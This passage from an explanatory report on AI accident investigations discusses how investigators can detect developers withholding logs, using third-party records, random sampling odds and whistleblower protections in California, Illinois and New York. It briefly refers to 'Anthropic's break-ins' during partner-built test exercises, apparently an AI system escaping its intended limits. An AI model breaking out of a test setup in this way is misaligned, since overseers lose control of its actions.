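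Real companies do not calculate this precisely. F should also include lost contracts and prison sentences, and at Cruise the lost permits mattered far more than the fines. Many managers also tell the truth because they think they should. But the calculation still suggests that American state penalties would do little to deter a large developer with a lot to hide.

The condition also requires detection, and governments have spent less on it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risk while giving public bodies the power to verify it. Verification will depend on people who can recognise an incomplete set of logs. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that, for AI agents, governments are struggling to provide the necessary expertise and money.

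### How to find what is missing

Investigators can best detect selective disclosure with records that the developer did not make, such as a bank's log of its requests to the model or a cloud company's bills. If the cloud company charged for 500 hours of testing and the developer's transcripts account for only 430, the investigators know to ask about the other 70.

Investigators can also make random checks. Suppose they draw 150 requests from the bank's log and ask the developer for its record of each. If 2% of the developer's relevant logs are missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

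1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that the bank's log is complete, that the investigators choose each record randomly and independently, and that every missing record shows up as a gap when they ask for it. It also assumes that the developer doesn't know which records they will choose, because it could then restore just those. If the developer deleted whole days of logs, investigators who sampled many records from only a few days would have a lower chance of detecting the deletion than the formula gives.

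The number of records investigators need to check at random for a 95% chance of finding a gap is about three divided by the share missing. Random checks are therefore good at exposing careless or large-scale omissions but poor at finding a few carefully chosen ones. If a developer removed four transcripts out of 100,000, a sample of 150 would have only a 0.6% chance of including one of them. By the same formula, a 95% chance would take about 75,000 records, and at that point investigators might as well compare the whole log by computer.

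A gap in the records does not prove obstruction, because a server may have crashed or the two companies may count requests differently. The investigators should ask for an explanation, draw another sample from the same period, and suspect concealment only if the gaps follow a pattern, such as clustering around the time of the failure.

Many of the incidents described earlier happened in developers' own tests, where no customer had a matching log, so investigators may have to rely on someone inside the company. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from adopting rules that stop certain employees from reporting violations of the law or dangers to public health or safety, as ZwillGen explains. Those employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini.

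Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) adds that whistleblowers are entitled to monthly updates on the developer's response to their report. The developer must also give a yearly notice of their rights to the staff who manage the risk of critical incidents. Illinois's law includes similar protections, but New York's RAISE Act has none (DLA Piper, 2026).

Even California's whistleblower protection has gaps. It covers employees responsible for safety risks, which may exclude an engineer who maintains the logging system, even though that engineer may be the first to notice that transcripts are missing. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections. Staff at the partner that built the exercises behind Anthropic's break-ins might have known about the configuration error before anyone at Anthropic did. A law on AI accident investigations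 should protect anyone who tells investigators about missing evidence, including contractors and the staff of partner companies.
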